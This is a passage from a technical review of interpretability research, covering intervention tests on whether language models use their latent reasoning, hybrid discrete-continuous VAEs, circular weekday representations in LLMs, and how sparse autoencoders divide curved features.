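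On the same 300 problems, CALR got 64.3% right. Accuracy fell to 1.4% with another problem's latents and 0.8% with none, even though the model still had the question. When Wei and colleagues removed the question and kept the latents, accuracy was 61.9%. The decoded text contained 74% of the arithmetic steps for the right problem and 7% of those for a different one.

These tests favor CALR in two ways. First, CALR often had to answer with the question hidden during training, whereas DLR and RoT did not. Second, the decoder that measured the content of CALR's latents had also helped to train them. But neither advantage explains why swapping the latents ruined CALR's answers, because in that test the question was visible and no decoder was involved.

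Wei and colleagues also tested whether CALR uses particular intermediate results. CALR produces its vectors in four blocks of eight, and each block depends on the earlier ones. The researchers paired problems with the same final answer but different first results. The pen problem, for example, goes from 12 to 10. A second problem might start with five packs of three pens and subtract five, going from 15 to 10. If the model takes 15 from the second problem and continues with the first, it should subtract two and answer 13, which is wrong for both.

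They inserted the second block from the other problem and had the model regenerate the last two blocks. They then gave the frozen reader the original first two blocks with the new last two. In two sets of 120 problems, the reader gave the predicted wrong answer 75% and 80% of the time. When they changed the second block only in the reader's input and kept the original later blocks, the reader gave this answer 0.8% of the time. The model had therefore carried the borrowed number into its later steps.

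This is strong evidence that the model uses these states, because the researchers predicted a specific new answer, not just a drop in accuracy. Damaging a model can make it fail for many reasons, but few of them would produce 13. The latents here were continuous, so a model doesn't need discrete codes to have intermediate states that it uses and people can decode.

The results fit the diagnosis but don't isolate the effect of the objective, because CALR also differs from RoT in its training stages and in how it compresses the images. When Wei and colleagues removed some components one at a time, accuracy fell from 63.8% to 56.3% without the frozen reader in the last stage of training, but they didn't report whether the model also relied less on its latents. Training DLR's codes with a reader that can't see the question would test the diagnosis more directly, and would show whether the model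 can learn to rely on discrete codes too.

### Other intervention tests

Several other studies have found continuous latents that models hardly use. One of them, *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), has the same first author as the DLR paper, Shuochen Chang. Chang's team trained a linear map that could largely recover a model's representation of a written step from its continuous latents, and they call the latents "faithful" encodings of the reasoning. Yet removing all the latents changed only 10.7% of answers, and replacing them with those from another problem changed 2.5%, while replacing written reasoning changed 95%.

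Chang and colleagues also adjusted an early latent in the direction that made the correct answer more likely, which changed 24.1% of answers. They take this as evidence that the latents have a causal role. The result shows that the latents can affect the answer, but the researchers used the correct answer to choose the adjustment. The model may not use the latents this way without the adjustment.

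The result for written reasoning complicates Wei and colleagues' diagnosis. A model that writes out its steps can normally see the question too, and its training doesn't have to include a reader that can't see the question. If seeing the question were enough to make a model ignore its intermediate steps, replacing written reasoning should have had little effect. One difference is that a language model learns to read text before it learns to reason in steps, while latent vectors and new codes are unfamiliar to it.

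Models that reason about images show a similar pattern to RoT. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tested four continuous systems and found that each kept roughly the same accuracy under at least one method of replacing its latents with uninformative ones. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) used the same vector in every latent position for every image in one of these systems, Monet, and its answers hardly changed. Replacing latents with random noise also made little difference. The only large drop in performance came from setting the latents close to zero in one version of a model, which then started repeating itself.

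The choice of replacement matters. If the model stays accurate with even one uninformative replacement, the original content wasn't necessary. Other replacements may break the model only because they are too unlike anything in training. For tests on written reasoning, *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) adds a useful control by making the same kind of change at an equal number of randomly chosen positions outside the reasoning. If changing the reasoning has no larger effect than this placebo, the result is little evidence about the reasoning itself.

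Whether changing a latent affects the answer also depends on when the change is made. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) used pairs of short sequential problems with the same last input but different intermediate results. Swapping the model's activations at the marker that opens the latent sequence changed the answer to the other problem's in 90.1% of cases. Swapping them at the first two latent positions did so in 80.1% and 71.5% of cases, but at the fifth in only 0.5%. Testing only the later positions would have wrongly suggested that these continuous latents didn't affect the answer. In a tiny two-layer model, *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) likewise found that replacing activations redirected the output only when done early enough for later computation to pass the change on.

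Some discrete tokens aren't designed to be readable. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) added new tokens to a language model and trained it to produce a short sequence of them before each answer. The tokens have no assigned meaning, and no decoder translates them. On MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems, the model did about as well as with written steps, with up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens. This doesn't prove that the model uses the tokens, since DLR also beat direct answering even though it hardly needed its codes.

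In the first stage of training, however, the model can use a written solution at the token positions, but only the question and the tokens when it produces the answer. This encourages the model to pass information through the token positions, though it can still use the question directly.

That information could be in the continuous hidden vectors that the model computes at each token's position, rather than in the tokens themselves. The model can use these vectors when it produces the answer. In the first round of training, Ramji and colleagues choose the tokens at random, so any information about the solution that the model gets from those positions must come through the hidden vectors. The finished model chooses its own tokens, but it still computes hidden vectors. Even a complete dictionary of the tokens could therefore miss part of what the model uses.

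## When is a continuous latent easier to interpret?

Slant, age and temperature vary by degree. A single number can represent such a quantity directly, because a larger value means more of it and a small difference means a small change. Categories can represent it too, but they lose precision and can hide the order of the values.

### Ten bins for a slant

Suppose a handwritten stroke can lean at any angle within a 180-degree range, and a ten-way unit divides this range into equal bins of 18 degrees. A reader who takes the middle of the bin as the slant can be wrong by up to 9 degrees, and is wrong by 4.5 degrees on average if all angles are equally common. Reducing the largest error to 1 degree takes 90 bins, so the reader has to name 90 values instead of ten.

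The bins also don't show which slants are similar. Bin 3 lies next to bin 4, but their one-hot vectors are as far apart as those of bins 3 and 10. If the model learned the bins without labels, the numbering is arbitrary, so two neighbouring bins could be numbered 8 and 1. Someone could recover the order by decoding an image from each bin and sorting the images by eye. If the latent is a single number, such as 45 degrees for one image and 63 for another, the order and the distance are both obvious.

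Finite scalar quantization and latent quantization solve part of this problem because their levels are ordered. Ten levels still allow errors of up to 9 degrees, but adding levels makes the slant more precise, and a unit with 90 levels still needs only one name, "slant". Much of the continuous latent's advantage therefore comes from order, which a discrete unit can also have.

Unlike the angles in this example, a learned latent's values have no units. To find out how many degrees of slant a value of 0.8 represents, someone has to compare it with images whose slant they know.

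### Getting a model to use both kinds

InfoGAN and Dupont's VAE have both discrete and continuous latents, but a model may not use both kinds. In Dupont's first experiments, the VAE did not use its categorical unit, probably because continuous latents can carry more information.

Dupont solved this by giving each kind of latent its own target. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(x|z,c)] - \gamma\,|D_z - C_z| - \gamma\,|D_c - C_c|$$

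where D_z and D_c are the penalties for the continuous latents z and the discrete latents c, C_z and C_c are the targets, and γ sets how strictly the model has to meet them. A penalty below its target now costs as much as one above it. On MNIST, both targets rose steadily from 0 to 5 nats over 25,000 training steps, except that the discrete one stopped at its maximum of 2.30.

Meeting the discrete target doesn't guarantee a useful unit. D_c reaches 2.30 nats whenever the encoder puts all its probability on one category, even if that category is the same for every image. Only the reconstruction term encourages the encoder to assign different categories to different images.

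On MNIST, the method learned digit type first, then angle and width, and its categorical unit alone identified the digit in 88.7% of test images. Dupont also trained purely continuous VAEs with a wide range of settings, and they all mixed digit type with the continuous factors. Adding a categorical unit can therefore make the continuous latents easier to interpret, because they no longer have to represent a factor that doesn't vary continuously.

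The right number of categories depends on the data. With fewer than ten categories on MNIST, the model tended to merge similar digits such as 4 and 9. With more than ten, it split digits by style, for example separating 7s with a middle stroke from 7s without one. On photographs of faces, a unit with more than 100 categories began to encode the angle of the face, which is a continuous factor.

A hybrid model doesn't always separate factors better than a purely continuous one. The dSprites images have three shapes and four other factors that Dupont treats as continuous. The hybrid scored 0.69 on a standard measure of disentanglement, while the purely continuous β-VAE and FactorVAE scored 0.73 and 0.82. Dupont points out that the shapes differ by only a few pixels, and suggests that continuous latents may be enough when no discrete factor is prominent.

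*Discond-VAE* (2020) criticizes Dupont's model for assuming that the discrete and continuous latents are independent. In photographs of faces, the size of a moustache depends on gender, so a latent that ignores gender can't represent it properly. The paper proposes a model with some continuous latents that are independent of the category and others that depend on it. This may describe faces better, but a reader might have to name each dependent latent separately for each category.

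### Brain scans and survey answers

In *Characterizing Continuous and Discrete Hybrid Latent Spaces for Structural Connectomes*, Rudravaram, Zuo and colleagues (2025) applied a hybrid VAE to maps of the connections between brain regions. They had one MRI scan from each of 5,761 people, taken at ten sites, counting each combination of scanner and scanning protocol as a site. When they used Dupont's targets, the model often left the discrete categories unused.

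Rudravaram and colleagues instead multiplied the mean and log-variance of each continuous latent by a number λ, which rose from 0 to 1 over the first 3,500 training steps. At λ = 0, the continuous latents are pure noise, so only the discrete unit can carry information about the scan, which gives it a head start. They describe this as guaranteed control of capacity, but the guarantee holds only at λ = 0. At λ = 0.1, for example, the encoder could cancel the scaling by multiplying its outputs by ten.

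The discrete unit came to encode the site. With ten categories, it matched the true sites with an adjusted Rand index of 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match. Clustering the latents of an ordinary VAE did significantly worse, as did clustering after principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. However, Rudravaram and colleagues tested significance on 1,000 resamples of the data, which can make even small differences look significant, and they don't report how much the results vary between training runs.

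Site is plausibly a discrete factor, since each scan comes from a single scanner. But Rudravaram and colleagues leave open whether the continuous latents encode age or cognitive decline, so the study shows only what the discrete half of the hybrid learned.

*Probabilistic Digital Twins of Users* trained a VAE on survey responses from 2,058 people, with about 1,144 responses per person. The latents for users formed only weak clusters. One latent, number 33, tracked how strongly people express opinions, which seems to vary by degree. People with high values gave about 63 more extreme answers, such as "strongly agree", and about 73 fewer neutral answers than people with low values.

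The weak clusters mostly differed along this same latent, so naming them as types of people would just divide one scale into segments. But the study didn't include a model with discrete latents for comparison. Because Gaussian latents can rotate, another training run could also spread opinion strength across several of them. The study suggests that richer data might reveal more distinct types.

### Days of the week on a circle

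A single number is a poor fit for a quantity that repeats. If we number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, Sunday and Monday are at opposite ends of the scale even though they are consecutive days. Placing the days around a circle keeps them next to each other. With Monday at 0 degrees, each day is 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees further round. Saturday is at 257.1 degrees, and moving two days forward adds 102.9 degrees, which leads back to Monday.

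If the days of the week lie on a circle, each day has two coordinates, and neither coordinate alone corresponds to a simple concept. Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78), so the first coordinate is the same for both. Anyone who inspects one latent at a time would probably consider both coordinates uninterpretable, although they are easy to interpret together.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found days of the week and months arranged in circles in the hidden vectors of the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. To test whether models use these circles, they asked questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral got 31 of 49 right, and Llama 3 8B got 29. The researchers then moved the point on the circle to a different day and replaced the rest of the hidden vector with its average. In early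 layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden vector with one from a prompt about the other day.

GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so a model can have a readable circle without being able to calculate with it.

### Is the circle continuous?

The days formed seven clusters with no points between them, but Engels and colleagues found that the phrase "very early on Monday" moved the representation slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. This suggested the circle might represent time continuously.

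In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) fitted a smooth ring through the representations of the seven days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B, then moved the hidden vector around it in equal steps at an early layer. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days, so they concluded that the ring behaves more like seven discrete states.

They also tested whether the gaps between days represent anything. Stating a clock time moved a day's vector by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts. Steering the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A step of the same size in another direction, which separates early from late, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

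When a prompt left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the vector moved inwards from one of the two days, so these prompts didn't fill the gaps between days on the ring either.

Llama therefore seems to keep the day and the time of day in nearly separate directions, like a hybrid VAE with a discrete latent for the day and a continuous latent for the time. But the days are in calendar order, which one-hot categories wouldn't show.

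Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weekdays are discrete and that a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found smooth shapes in Llama 3.1 8B for several such concepts, including age and temperature. Colours formed a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it. When the researchers steered the model from one value of a concept to another, its output changed smoothly.

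However, they saw the same smooth change between Wednesday and Thursday, so the test may not distinguish a continuous feature from a discrete one. Gupta and colleagues found that steering around the weekday ring had a smooth effect near the output but a step-like effect in an early layer.

A fitted curve can also describe the data poorly. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted a helix to the hidden vectors that track a running count of characters, which a model needs to break lines at the right width. For counts from 20 to 300, the R² was only 0.18 (1 would be a perfect fit), though the fit was much better over a narrower range.

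### How a sparse autoencoder divides a curve

A sparse autoencoder could describe a circle with only two units. For a circle of radius 1, suppose the constant vector is (−1, −1) and the units have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The strengths 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ then reproduce the point at angle θ, so a reader could recover the angle from them. But both units are active almost everywhere on the circle, and their total strength averages 2.

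The penalty on total strength favours a different solution. Suppose there is no constant vector, n directions are spaced evenly around the circle, and the two nearest to each point reconstruct it exactly. The average total strength is then

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

which is 1.27 for four directions, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for 24. More directions mean a lower penalty, so training rewards dividing the circle into shorter and shorter arcs.

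In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) saw this happen when they trained autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 units on a circle. They worry that a common curved feature could use up units that would otherwise represent rarer features. In one simulation, an autoencoder with 100 million units found only 3 million features, because a single curved feature took most of the units.

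That simulation assumed that adding units to the curve would keep reducing the loss. When Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on shapes whose points varied in distance from the centre, the loss stopped falling early. The circles that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 also vary in radius, which gives some reason to doubt that the extreme case occurs in practice, but Michaud and colleagues leave the question open.

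### Are the pieces readable?

Dividing a curve into pieces may not matter to a reader if each piece has a clear name. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and found units that respond to particular days of the week. For years, some units carried information about the decade, while others fired for every tenth year and so tracked the last digit. A reader could identify 1987 from a unit for the 1980s and a unit for years ending in 7. This matches how people write years and may be easier to read than a position on a curve.

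This defence works best when each unit covers its own part of the curve, which Bhalla and colleagues call shattering. Most of their results showed what they call dilution, where many partly redundant units covered the same curve and some responded to a mixture of things. They show that some units are selective, but they didn't ask people to name the units or predict when they would fire.

It also matters whether the pieces correspond to anything in the model. If the model represents weekdays as seven discrete states, describing them with seven units named after the days loses only the order of the days. For temperature or age, the boundaries between units may be as arbitrary as those between the ten bins for slant. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this could explain why sparse autoencoders learn different units in different training runs, since many ways of dividing a curve work equally well.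 It could also explain why amplifying a single unit often steers a model poorly, since this can push the hidden vector off the curve.

A list of units, even well-named ones, doesn't show which units belong to the same curve or how they are ordered. Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping units with similar directions, but this didn't work well when Bhalla and colleagues tried it on colours, days and temperature. Grouping units by whether they tend to fire together or tend not to worked better. Bhalla and colleagues also found a feature this way that they hadn't been looking for, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They still consider the method unreliable, because units that respond to several things blur the groups.
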